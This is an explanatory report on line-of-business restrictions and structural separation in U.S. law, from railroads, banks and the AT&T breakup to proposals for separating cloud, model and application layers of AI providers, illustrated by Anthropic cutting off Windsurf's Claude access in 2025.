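# Line-of-business restrictions on AI foundation model providers

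## What a line-of-business restriction is, and how it was used before AI (1906 to 2022)

A line-of-business restriction forbids a firm in one business from also operating in another named business. Several companies that develop large AI models sell both access to those models and finished products that run on them, so they compete with some of their own customers. Applied to AI, a line-of-business restriction would keep a dominant provider of models or cloud computing out of the markets its customers serve. The United States has applied such rules for more than a century, mostly to railroads, banks and telephone companies.

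*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the case of Windsurf, a startup that sold an assistant for writing and reviewing computer code. By default, the assistant sent users' requests to a version of Claude, an AI model that Windsurf paid Anthropic to use. Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code. A supplier in that position has a reason to weaken its rival by overcharging for an input the rival needs, degrading it or denying it, which economists call foreclosure. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access in 2025, citing a reported takeover of Windsurf by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A supplier also has a reason to hold back, because it loses revenue when it drives a customer away. Which incentive is stronger depends on the profits in each business, but a rule that bars a company from being in both makes it unnecessary to find out.

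Windsurf sold an application, a product for end users built on a model. It bought access to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, through an application programming interface (API), the paid connection that lets a firm's software send requests to a model the firm does not own. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024), which applies the precedents below to AI, describes the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In its example, a person types a question into ChatGPT, the application. ChatGPT calls on the model GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. A firm that operates at two or more layers is vertically integrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate at all four.

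A line-of-business restriction is a form of structural separation, a family of rules that keep two businesses under different owners or in separate companies. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) distinguishes complete bans, which keep a firm out of the second business, from partial bans, which let it enter only in a prescribed form, typically through a separate affiliate. The main alternative to separation is a neutrality rule, which requires a provider to serve similarly situated customers, and its own products, on equal terms. Common carriage is an older version of this rule. Under a neutrality rule, Anthropic could keep selling Claude Code, but it would have to supply the model to Windsurf on the same terms as to Claude Code.

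A ban on being in both businesses removes a firm's reason to discriminate, while a neutrality rule forbids discrimination but leaves the reason in place. To enforce a ban, a regulator has to find out what a firm owns and controls, whereas enforcing neutrality requires repeatedly comparing prices, speeds and terms across customers when the provider holds most of the data. Either can be an ex ante rule, which is set in advance for a whole industry, rather than a lawsuit after harm has occurred. Legislators have often used bans and neutrality rules together.

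### Railroads and coal

By 1900 a handful of railroads had captured the market for anthracite, the hard coal of Pennsylvania. Six firms owned 90 percent of the deposits, and the railroads would not supply independent mine owners with enough cars to get their coal to market. The Interstate Commerce Act already forbade railroads to discriminate among shippers. Since that had not worked, Congress included a separation requirement in the Hepburn Act of 1906.

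The provision, known as the commodities clause, made it unlawful from May 1, 1908 for a railroad company to carry across state lines any article "manufactured, mined, or produced by it, or under its authority." It also covered any article that the railroad owned in whole or in part, or in which it had "any interest, direct or indirect." Railroads could still haul what they needed for their own operations. They could also haul their own timber, because several senators argued that lines built only to carry lumber would otherwise go bankrupt. An earlier draft had also covered pipelines, but the oil and gas industry got them removed. A railroad could still own a mine, but it could not carry the mine's coal to another state, so an anthracite railroad had little reason to keep one.

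The railroads had a fair complaint, because Pennsylvania had spent half a century encouraging them to buy coal land and had written the right to mine into some of their charters. In 1905 the railroads that the government later sued carried about four-fifths of all anthracite to other states and Canada, and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70 to 75 percent of that coal.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1909 as *United States v. Delaware & Hudson*. The government argued that Congress had meant to separate carrying coal from mining it, so a railroad had to dispose of all its coal holdings, including shares in coal companies. The Court thought this reading raised grave constitutional questions and chose a narrower one. A railroad could carry coal it had mined if it had sold the coal in good faith before the journey began. Owning stock in a genuine coal company did not give the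 railroad an "interest" in that company's coal. Justice John Harlan, dissenting, warned that railroads would find ways to defeat the law's purpose.

In a 1915 case, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad had set up a coal company with $6.8 million in capital and planned to sell it the coal at the mouth of the mine, before transportation began. The two firms shared directors and an office building, a vice president of the railroad was president of the coal company, and the railroad dictated the contract between them. The Court held that they were not trading at arm's length. It had already ruled in 1911 against a railroad that ran its coal company like a department, and in 1920 it ruled against a holding company that owned both a railroad and a mine. By then, Khan finds, the courts looked at how much control one firm had over the other, regardless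 of their formal legal structure. Some observers still doubted that the Act had succeeded, because railroads continued to dominate coal, partly through banks that held interests in both.

The statute left open how large a stake is too large, and the parties litigated that question for about twelve years. The same question arises in AI, where Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without owning it outright.

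### Banks and commerce

The separation of banking and commerce goes back to the charter of the Bank of England. Khan explains it with the example of a bank that owns a copper business. The bank could refuse credit to other copper companies, or lend on good terms to borrowers who agreed to buy its copper. Congress codified the separation in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which forbade companies that controlled banks to acquire nonbanking businesses and gave them two years to sell those they had. One exception let them keep subsidiaries whose work the Federal Reserve judged "so closely related to the business of banking" as to be a proper part of it, but the Federal Reserve granted it very rarely.

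The Act applied only to companies that controlled two or more banks. By 1970 the six largest banks in the country had each avoided it by forming a holding company with a single bank, which was free to enter commerce. That year Congress extended the prohibition to one-bank holding companies. Retailers have also tried to enter banking. In 2005 Walmart, Home Depot and Target moved to acquire industrial loan companies, insured lenders that would have let them finance their own sales. Walmart withdrew its application in 2007 after opposition from business groups, unions and members of Congress, and a regulatory moratorium stalled the others.

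The Federal Reserve loosened the separation in the late 1990s and 2000s, and large banks moved into trading and storing raw materials until public criticism around 2013 led many of them to sell those businesses. Still, banking is the only regime Khan studied that authorities did not eventually abolish on the ground that the market had changed. Congress also had a reason for the separation that does not depend on monopoly, since biased lending distorts the allocation of credit and banks have public backing that their commercial rivals lack.

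### The breakup of AT&T

The closest precedent for AI is probably the telephone network, since firms that needed access to it also competed with its owner. In the 1970s the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service in the United States, about 85 percent of long-distance service and 82 percent of telephone equipment. MCI, a new long-distance company, needed AT&T's local lines to complete most of its calls, and AT&T tried to deny it access. Rival equipment makers also had trouble connecting their devices to the network. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the parties settled in 1982.

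The settlement took the form of a consent decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982). AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. It kept long distance and equipment. But the regional companies still held the local monopoly, and if they had been free to start long-distance or equipment businesses of their own, the old conflict would have come back under new names. So the decree barred each of them from:

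- providing long-distance service between the calling areas that the decree defined, or "information services," a term that covered almost any generating, storing, processing or retrieving of information over telephone lines;
- manufacturing or providing telecommunications products or customers' equipment;
- offering anything else, apart from local service and access to it, "that is not a natural monopoly service actually regulated by tariff."

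The decree softened these bans by letting the regional companies sell telephones, though not make them, and publish printed directories. It also imposed a neutrality duty, which required them to give every long-distance carrier and information provider access "equal in type, quality, and price" to what AT&T received. The court would lift a restriction if a regional company, which bore the burden of proof, showed that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to hold back rivals in the business it wanted to enter.

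The Justice Department argued for going beyond equal access because regulators could not stop an integrated monopoly from discriminating, so the law had to remove the incentive. Its antitrust chief, William Baxter, held that price regulation creates much of that incentive, because a firm that cannot raise its price for local calls will seek the profit in a related market where prices are not capped. Khan notes that this theory applies only to regulated industries. Model providers set their own API prices, so anyone who cites AT&T as a precedent for AI needs another explanation for why a provider would want to shut out its customers.

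Judge Harold Greene supervised the decree until 1996, ruling on repeated requests to relax it. During those years, the courts lifted the ban on information services. In its *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree*, the Justice Department asked the court to let one regional company, Ameritech, try out long-distance service in a limited area once it faced local competition. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then replaced the decree and let the regional companies offer long distance to their local customers with the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

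Economists disagree about whether the Bell breakup was worth it. The most favorable evidence concerns innovation. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not, before and after the breakup. Patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its output of important patents did not fall. Watzinger and Schnitzer acknowledge that patents are a noisy measure, though research spending in the industry jumped as well. They suggest a likely mechanism is that the Bell companies bought more of their equipment from other suppliers. The share they bought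 from AT&T's manufacturing arm fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

This is good evidence that the breakup helped, but weaker evidence that line-of-business bans did, because the estimate combines the effects of the divestiture, the equal-access duty and the bans. The shift in equipment buying came from local companies that no longer shared an owner with a manufacturer, and it might have happened even if the decree had let them enter other markets.

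*Costly Exercises in Futility* (Crandall 2003) accepts that competition in long distance and equipment "surely blossomed" after 1984 but argues that this did not require a breakup, because the FCC could have ordered equal access to the local lines. Canada, France, Germany and Italy did so without dividing their telephone companies, and Crandall writes that Canada achieved in five years what had taken the United States 20. The American bans led to years of argument in Judge Greene's courtroom over whether "long distance" included internet services, which did not exist when the parties signed, and whether a company barred from manufacturing could do the research and design for a new product. Crandall's earlier book, *After the Breakup*, was less negative about the overall result, finding that the efficiency gains from opening up the industry had more than offset the possible losses.

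Canada opened its long-distance market later and could learn from the American example, so its speed is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, the FCC had also tried every conduct remedy it had on AT&T before the breakup. Crandall's objection about the cost of setting boundaries for a changing technology is more convincing, and it applies at least as strongly to AI.

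### The Computer Inquiries

The FCC had meanwhile been weighing separation against neutrality in a neighboring market, data processing. By the 1960s, a new industry depended on telephone lines to sell data processing to remote customers. When the telephone companies began to enter that business, the FCC opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

The FCC's 1971 rule, known as "maximum separation," allowed a telephone company with more than $1 million in annual revenue to sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. The parent could not promote the subsidiary's services, use spare network capacity to process data, or favor the subsidiary in price, quality or the timing of installations. The FCC considered AT&T already barred from the market by a 1956 decree. In Khan's terms, the rule combined a partial ban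 with a neutrality duty. The FCC conceded that letting telephone companies use their spare capacity might lower costs, but decided that the risk of abuse outweighed the savings.

Some services both processed and carried data, so they fitted neither category. In 1980 the FCC redrew the line between "basic" service, meaning pure transmission, and "enhanced" service, which included email and voice mail. It also limited the separate-subsidiary requirement to the two largest companies, AT&T and GTE. Other carriers only had to sell transmission separately from their other services. In 1986 the FCC reversed its earlier judgment and found that the existing rules were reducing efficiency and innovation. It let telephone companies offer computing directly if they provided equal access to unbundled network functions, interconnection, and accounts that would show any subsidy from one business to the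 other.

A federal appeals court twice rejected the change, finding that the FCC had not explained why the weaker safeguards would prevent discrimination. Interim rules applied until the 1996 Act. Within 15 years, the FCC had taken opposite positions on the same industry, and people still disputed how much integration saved and how much discrimination went undetected, facts that might have settled the question.

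### Digital platforms

Khan, who went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission, revived the subject in 2019 with Amazon, Google, Apple and Facebook in mind. Each ran a platform that other businesses needed to reach customers, and each sold its own products there. One danger was self-preferencing, where a platform treats its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it. European and Indian authorities had found that Google did this in its search results. The other was that a platform can see what its business customers sell and to whom, and can copy what works. Merchants on Amazon complained of this.

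Khan doubts that a neutrality rule would be enough on its own. Digital discrimination can be too subtle for its victim to notice, and a small firm that does notice has to bring a complaint against its most important business partner. Enforcement is also slow, even for a company with plenty of lawyers. In 2011, the news company Bloomberg complained that the cable operator Comcast had placed its channel unfavorably, in breach of a merger condition, and the FCC took more than two years to decide. Khan leans toward full separation of ownership, because internal walls around data need constant monitoring. The ban would cover only markets where the platform competes with businesses that rely on it, and regulators would review it every two or three years.

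Khan also concedes that separation has drawbacks. It may raise prices, because an integrated firm can avoid charging two profit margins on one product. A platform that cannot enter nearby markets may also invest less in itself. Khan replies that outside firms are more likely to produce radical innovations and would invest more if they did not fear being copied. That is plausible, but the answer will vary by industry, as Khan says, and closer study might show that few markets warrant separation.

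Two years later, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed such a ban. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ending Platform Monopolies Act* (2021) would have barred the operator of a covered platform from owning, controlling or having a beneficial interest in another line of business that used the platform to sell or provide products or services, that offered something the platform required business users to buy in return for access or better placement, or that gave rise to a conflict of interest. The bill defined a conflict of interest as the "incentive and ability" to favor the operator's own products or to disadvantage a competitor's. It did not require proof that the operator had acted on that incentive.

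A platform fell under the bill if it met three conditions:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Users | At least 50 million monthly users in the United States, or 100,000 monthly business users there |
| Size of owner | Annual sales or market value above $600 billion, adjusted for inflation |
| Dependence | A "critical trading partner," able to impede a business user's access to its customers or to a tool or service it needs to serve them |

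The bill defined ownership far more precisely than the Hepburn Act. Control meant holding at least 25 percent of a company's stock, profits, assets on dissolution or board seats, and anyone with access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions had a "beneficial interest." The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3825* (2021), which Representative Jerrold Nadler offered in committee, dropped beneficial interest from the prohibition and kept only "own or control." Operators would have had two years to comply before facing civil penalties.

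LegiScan's *US HB3825* lists 18 Democratic and seven Republican sponsors and records that the committee ordered the amended bill reported on June 24, 2021. The bill went no further and lapsed when Congress adjourned on January 3, 2023, the date Digital Policy Alert's *Ending Platform Monopolies Act* gives for its rejection. The same Congress also did not enact a conduct rule, the U.S. Congress' *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, which would not have restricted what large platforms could own but would have forbidden them to "unfairly preference" their own products.

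The 2021 bill would have only partly fit AI models. Claude Code uses Claude to provide a service, which roughly matches the first of the three situations, and a model provider can withhold a tool that a business user needs. But the bill defined an online platform as a place where users post content, trade with one another or run searches, and Windsurf did none of these things through Anthropic's API. It was buying an input to its own product, so a ban meant for model providers would need to define the covered firm as a supplier of such inputs.

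## The proposal of 2023 and 2024: separating cloud computing from the AI businesses above it

In October 2023, Narechania and Sitaraman circulated a draft arguing that governments should regulate AI with tools they had long used on railroads and telephone companies. They published the article in 2024. In both versions, they consider every layer of the AI stack but propose structural separation only between cloud computing and the layers above it. For foundation models, they suggest a neutrality rule. Under their plan, Google would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI models, while Anthropic could keep selling both Claude and Claude Code.

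Their argument begins with how few firms control the lower layers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, at up to $200 million each. When they wrote, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the chips that AI developers use most. Amazon had more than 30 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft had nearly 20 percent, and Google came third. Narechania and Sitaraman expect the cloud oligopoly to last, because data centers are very expensive to build and customers find it hard to leave. Cloud companies sometimes charge "egress fees" to customers who move their data elsewhere, and the customers' engineers have to learn a new system. Some businesses said even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

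Models are a harder case. Training a model costs a great deal but answering each additional query costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, but expects intense competition among less capable models. Sitaraman's later post, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, described the model layer as "more competitive" than chips or cloud computing. By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had caught up with the American leaders at a fraction of the cost. This competition is a good reason to separate the cloud first, since a permanent ban makes more sense where market power is likely to last.

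### The expected harms, and why lawsuits would not be enough

Narechania and Sitaraman expect AI companies to abuse their position as earlier platforms did. Besides overcharging a rival or refusing to supply it, a model provider could give its own product team early access to a better model. Vipra and Korinek give an example of unequal access from 2023, when OpenAI let a few companies build on GPT-4 before its release. One of them was the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested.

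Another worry is that a cloud provider will copy other companies' software and sell its own version, as several software companies have accused Amazon's cloud division of doing. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database. Investors who expect such copying may refuse to fund startups close to a dominant platform's business, an area that venture capitalists call the "kill zone." Lock-in makes these problems worse because customers who cannot easily leave have to put up with them.

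Most of this evidence comes from cloud computing and older platforms. Narechania and Sitaraman had little evidence that a model provider had squeezed an application running on its API, so their argument about that layer was mainly a prediction. Developers were already worried about it, though. In a 2023 interview, Altman promised that OpenAI would not compete with its customers, but the interviewer later took the interview down at OpenAI's request.

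Antitrust law already forbids some abuses of market power, but Narechania and Sitaraman think that plaintiffs in AI cases would struggle to win. The precedent closest to the API problem is *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2009. AT&T sold wholesale access to its high-speed lines to rival internet providers and also sold internet service directly to the public. The rivals complained that AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little, that they could not compete. The Court ruled against them because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them wholesale access, and therefore no duty to offer terms that let them compete. A startup that accused a model provider of the same tactic would probably lose for the same reason.

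Other doctrines offer little more help. To prove predatory pricing, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. The "essential facilities" doctrine would require a monopolist to share something its rivals need and cannot feasibly duplicate, if sharing is practical. A cloud network or a leading model might qualify, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine.

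Even a strong antitrust case can take years, and it binds only one company. By the time a court rules, customers may have committed to one provider and rivals may have closed. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer rules set in advance, with antitrust enforcement as a complement. They acknowledge that a badly designed rule could itself keep new firms out.

Critics often reply that AI changes too fast for rules written in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, and that waiting makes regulation harder because an established industry has more political power to block it. This is convincing for cloud computing but less so for models, since Sitaraman's own description of the model market became more favorable within about two years.

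### Where the line falls

Narechania and Sitaraman write in the published article that separation would turn cloud companies into something like electric utilities, selling computing capacity to anyone for any purpose. They hope these companies would then put more effort into improving the cloud itself.

They do not propose separating chips from cloud computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design chips for their own data centers, and a chip built for a particular task can do it faster. They consider it an open question whether this benefit outweighs the harm to competition. If regulators decided that chips and cloud computing belong together, they could separate both from the AI businesses above them.

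The proposal changed in tone more than in substance between 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 draft and *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania from the same month, would separate cloud computing from the AI businesses above it, as the 2024 article would. Both are firmer than the article about neutrality for cloud companies. The draft says these companies "should" treat all customers alike, while the article says they "could." All three versions say only that foundation models and APIs "could" be subject to neutrality rules. The draft and the brief also include a section on licensing that Sitaraman and Narechania dropped from the article. The brief suggests that the government might license some models for safety and require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

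Sitaraman's later post recommends separations "between layers in the AI tech stack, so firms are not vertically integrated," without singling out the cloud. Read literally, this recommendation would stop Anthropic from selling Claude Code. But the post is a short summary of the article, so it is weak evidence that Sitaraman had changed the proposal.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to neutrality mainly because they think it is easier to enforce. They are right about a cloud company that builds its own models, but the advantage is much less clear when the cloud company owns part of another company that builds them. The Hepburn Act raised the same problem. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) reports that by 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested $6 billion in Anthropic. A cloud rule that ignored these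 stakes would miss much of the integration that Narechania and Sitaraman object to, but they do not say how large a stake the rule would cover.

Separation would not remove the need for neutrality either. A cloud company with no models of its own could still refuse a customer, charge it more than others or set a price so high that it amounted to a refusal. During a chip shortage, for example, the manufacturer TSMC prioritized Apple's orders over those of companies making chips for PCs and networking equipment, although TSMC does not sell phones or computers itself. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with open access and equal, published prices, and they note that regulators have sometimes set the prices themselves.

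This weakens the argument that separation would be easy to enforce, because a regulator would still have to compare how the cloud company treats different customers. Separation would at least avoid the hardest comparison, between the price an outside customer pays and the price a company charges itself. That internal price is an accounting entry, which the company can set as it likes.

Vipra and Korinek, writing at the same time, are more cautious about separation. They accept that vertical integration can lower costs but point out that it also forces a newcomer to enter several markets at once. They would start with merger review, scrutiny of exclusive contracts and equal access to models, and break companies up by function only "as a last resort." One of their options would bar investors in frontier model companies from also investing in computing power or in products such as search. This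 expressly covers partial ownership, unlike Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal. Another option would stop companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using that research commercially, which goes much further than any separation between layers. They also warn that fierce competition could lead model developers to neglect safety.

Von Thun and Hanley want regulators to guarantee access to essential inputs such as computing power through neutrality rules and, "where necessary," structural separation. The Open Markets Institute, which published their report with Mozilla, describes the recommendation more forcefully in its own summary, as a way to break up concentrations of power across the stack. Neither the summary nor the report's list of recommendations specifies which businesses a company would have to give up.

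### Three versions of the line

Where the line is drawn matters a great deal to individual companies. The table below illustrates this, though no author or legislature has proposed it in this form. It assumes that each company keeps the business in the lower layer and gives up the one above, although some would do the opposite. Microsoft, for example, might stop developing models rather than give up the AI features in Office.

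| Company | Cloud computing separated from everything above it | Models separated from all applications | Models separated only from applications that compete with API customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models and AI products; probably its stake in Anthropic | The Gemini chatbot and the AI features in Search, Gmail and Docs | Coding assistants; perhaps the Gemini chatbot |
| Microsoft | Its own models and Copilot assistants; probably its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Copilot assistants, including those in Office and for programmers | The Copilot for programmers; perhaps the one in Office |
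| OpenAI | Nothing, unless it rents out computing capacity | ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | Codex; perhaps ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Nothing, unless it rents out computing capacity | The Claude chatbot and Claude Code | Claude Code; perhaps the Claude chatbot |

The cloud line, which is closest to what Narechania and Sitaraman proposed, would transform Google and Microsoft but would not affect the dispute between Anthropic and Windsurf. Separating models from all applications would cover that dispute, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up the products most people know them for. The third version would make a company's obligations depend on what its customers do, though it looks like a sensible compromise. If a law firm's supplier used Claude to build a new research tool, Anthropic might have to withdraw a similar product it had launched first. A workable rule would need a threshold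 for how much competition counts, and a way for companies to find out in advance whether they would cross it.

Chatbots are difficult to classify under either of the model lines. To a user, a simple chatbot is little more than the model with a box to type in, although in terms of how the software works, ChatGPT is reasonably described as an application and GPT-4 as the model beneath it. Vipra and Korinek observe that foundation models are "both a product and a feature," and compare the problem to Microsoft's bundling of the Internet Explorer browser with Windows 95. One could see the browser as an improvement to Windows or as a separate product that Microsoft was pushing on its customers.

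If a law treated the basic chatbot as part of the model, OpenAI could keep it, but would want to add web search, the ability to run code and links to online shops. In 2023 it was already introducing plugins that let ChatGPT order groceries from another company. At some point the chatbot would become an application, or even a platform where other businesses compete for customers, and a regulator would have to decide when. Judges and regulators had the same trouble defining "long distance" and "enhanced" telephone services.

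If the law instead treated every chatbot as an application, the rule would be clearer, but OpenAI would lose its most direct source of information about how people use its models. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves argue that such information can improve a model and give its owner a lasting advantage. A ban might therefore open the market to rivals but make the models worse. The third version of the line has the same problem, because a general chatbot can draft contracts, write code and tutor students, so it competes a little with almost every customer of the API.

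### Would separation help innovation?

Narechania and Sitaraman argue, as Khan does, that independent companies would invest more if they did not have to fear the platform they depend on. They cite economists' models of the kill zone and the growth of internet services under rules that kept network owners from discriminating. Studies of what happened when platform owners began competing with the businesses on their platforms test this argument more directly, and their results are mixed.

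In their 2018 study *Competing with Complementors*, Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu followed more than 160,000 products sold on Amazon by outside merchants. Over ten months, Amazon began selling about 3 percent of them itself, tending to choose popular, well-reviewed products. Shipping costs for these products fell and demand rose, relative to similar products that Amazon had left alone. But affected merchants, especially small ones, seemed less willing to expand on Amazon afterward. This supports the worry about discouraged entrepreneurs, though a ban would also have denied shoppers the cheaper shipping.

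Wen Wen and Feng Zhu found a similar response among developers of Android apps in their 2019 study *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*. When Google became more likely to enter a market, developers put less work into the apps it threatened and raised their prices. They shifted their innovation to new apps and to existing ones that Google did not threaten. Since many of the threatened apps already did much the same thing, Wen and Zhu suggest that some of the lost work would have been wasteful duplication.

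*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, by Jens Foerderer and colleagues (2018), is the study most at odds with the case for separation. The researchers used Google's 2015 launch of Google Photos as a natural experiment, drawing on a random sample of 6,620 Android apps. After the launch, the likelihood of a major update rose by 9.6 percent for photography apps relative to similar apps that the launch did not affect. The researchers attribute this to greater public interest in photography apps rather than a race to keep up with Google. Larger developers with a wider range of products responded most.

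None of these studies tested a ban, and the businesses in them did not depend on the platform in the way Windsurf did. An Amazon merchant can buy its stock from anyone, and a photography app does not have to pay Google each time it edits a picture, but Windsurf had to pay for the model behind its product. A supplier that controls a rival's costs can do more damage than one that only launches a competing app, so the studies are a poor guide to what happens when a model provider cuts off or overcharges a customer. They are better evidence about the effect of competition alone, and suggest that competition from a platform's owner is usually not enough to stop independent innovation.

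Barnett raised a different objection in 2026, arguing that partnerships between cloud companies and model developers are an efficient division of labor. The argument has some force, because developing a frontier model requires enormous amounts of money and computing power, which a cloud company can supply. Even von Thun and Hanley, who want regulators to undo exclusive partnerships that restrict competition, say high costs make it nearly impossible for an AI startup to survive without an outside sponsor.

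Narechania and Sitaraman do not deny that integration can have technical benefits, but they warn that companies may use technical arguments to defend arrangements that are profitable for other reasons. They would give a regulator the expertise and information-gathering powers to tell the difference. Companies can also divide the work without shared ownership. Microsoft could sell computing capacity to OpenAI under a long-term contract, as it would to any large customer, without holding a stake in the company or an exclusive right to supply it.

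This reply is more convincing for computing power than for money. A cloud company that invests in a model developer can expect to recover part of its investment when the developer buys computing from it, so it may accept risks that other investors would not. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a publicly owned cloud that would offer researchers and startups affordable capacity, but it would have to be extraordinarily large to replace what Microsoft, Google and Amazon have spent on OpenAI and Anthropic.

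## Model providers enter their customers' markets (2025 and 2026)

When Narechania and Sitaraman published their article, they were mostly predicting that model providers would compete with their own customers. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. Until then, programmers who wanted an AI coding assistant had mostly used Microsoft's GitHub Copilot or Cursor, a code editor that relied heavily on Claude and was one of Anthropic's best customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had roughly equal shares and together held more than 70 percent of the market.

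Anthropic then moved into other professions. In February 2026 it released plugins for legal and financial work that run in Claude Cowork, its platform for automating office tasks. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialized software and services to professionals, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors overreacted, because most law and finance firms will still want an outside vendor to check software they depend on. OpenAI's chief executive had promised in 2023 not to compete with the company's customers. In February 2026 OpenAI updated its coding agent, Codex, and released Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and run AI agents. Google also sells two coding tools. *Will Anthropic and OpenAI Stop Selling Businesses Their Most Advanced AI?* (Long Yue, 2026, in Chinese) reports that by August the design company Canva was also competing with Anthropic, its supplier,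 but does not report that Anthropic refused to supply it.

### Why sell applications?

The usual explanation for why model providers enter their customers' markets is that selling access to models will not earn enough to pay for them. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whom Brookings quotes, argued in January 2026 that if API prices fall to commodity levels, developers will "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure" on data centers, chips and energy. Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to spend $610 billion on capital investments in 2026, about triple the 2024 figure. J.P. Morgan calculated that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors in AI infrastructure to earn a 10 percent return.

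This argument could fill the gap in the AT&T precedent, since competition might hold down API prices as regulators had held down the price of local calls. But a provider facing that much competition can't easily shut out customers that are also its rivals, because they can buy an equally good model from another provider. Brookings mostly concedes this. It expects that a coding company cut off by Anthropic could turn to OpenAI or Google, and worries mainly that all three will start refusing competitors at the same time.

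Anthropic's accounts do not fit the thin-margin explanation very well either. Long reports that the company's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, and that it made an adjusted operating profit while API sales remained a core part of the business. These figures do not separate the profit on API access from the profit on applications, so they do not show whether API margins are thin. Long offers a simpler explanation, which is that specialized applications may pay better than API access even if API access pays well.

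### How much choice customers have

The most widely quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo has an interest in making Anthropic look successful, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The ranking can also change quickly. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023.

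Ramzanali and Rajan warn that this turnover could amount to a "serial monopoly," in which each leader has market power for only a few months after releasing a better model. In a fast-moving industry, they argue, a few months may be enough to give an application a lasting advantage over its rivals.

Menlo is also the source of the $37 billion that Ramzanali and Rajan say businesses spent on API access in 2025. That description is probably wrong. Menlo published the figure in a report on all generative AI in business, so it most likely covers applications and infrastructure too. A footnote in their paper cites an earlier Menlo report that put API spending at $8.4 billion in early 2025. The two numbers are compatible if the smaller one covers a single quarter, but it looks more like an annual rate, in which case the $37 billion must include much more than API access.

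Customers also have options outside the three leaders. They can run open-weight models, whose developers have published the numerical parameters, on computers of their choice. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated an 80 percent chance that a startup seeking the firm's backing uses a Chinese open-weight model. Larger application companies have begun to train their own models, and Long names as examples Cursor and the legal software company Harvey, which OpenAI's startup fund has backed.

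### Windsurf

By April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the companies had agreed on a deal, though neither announced one.

On June 3 Windsurf told its users that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for three Claude models. Cognition, which later bought Windsurf, hosts the message on its website as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that hosted the models, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the Claude models to free and trial users, except those who used their own Anthropic API key, and temporarily cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. It said it had always been willing to pay for Claude. Some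 users left for competitors, which suggests that customers did not see the leading models as interchangeable, at least at a few days' notice.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision at a conference that week by saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Kaplan gave the takeover as the main reason and limited computing capacity as another, and that Anthropic was getting more capacity from Amazon. Limited capacity alone cannot explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access in particular. Windsurf users with personal keys also used Anthropic's computing capacity, although fewer people would have gone to the trouble of getting a key.

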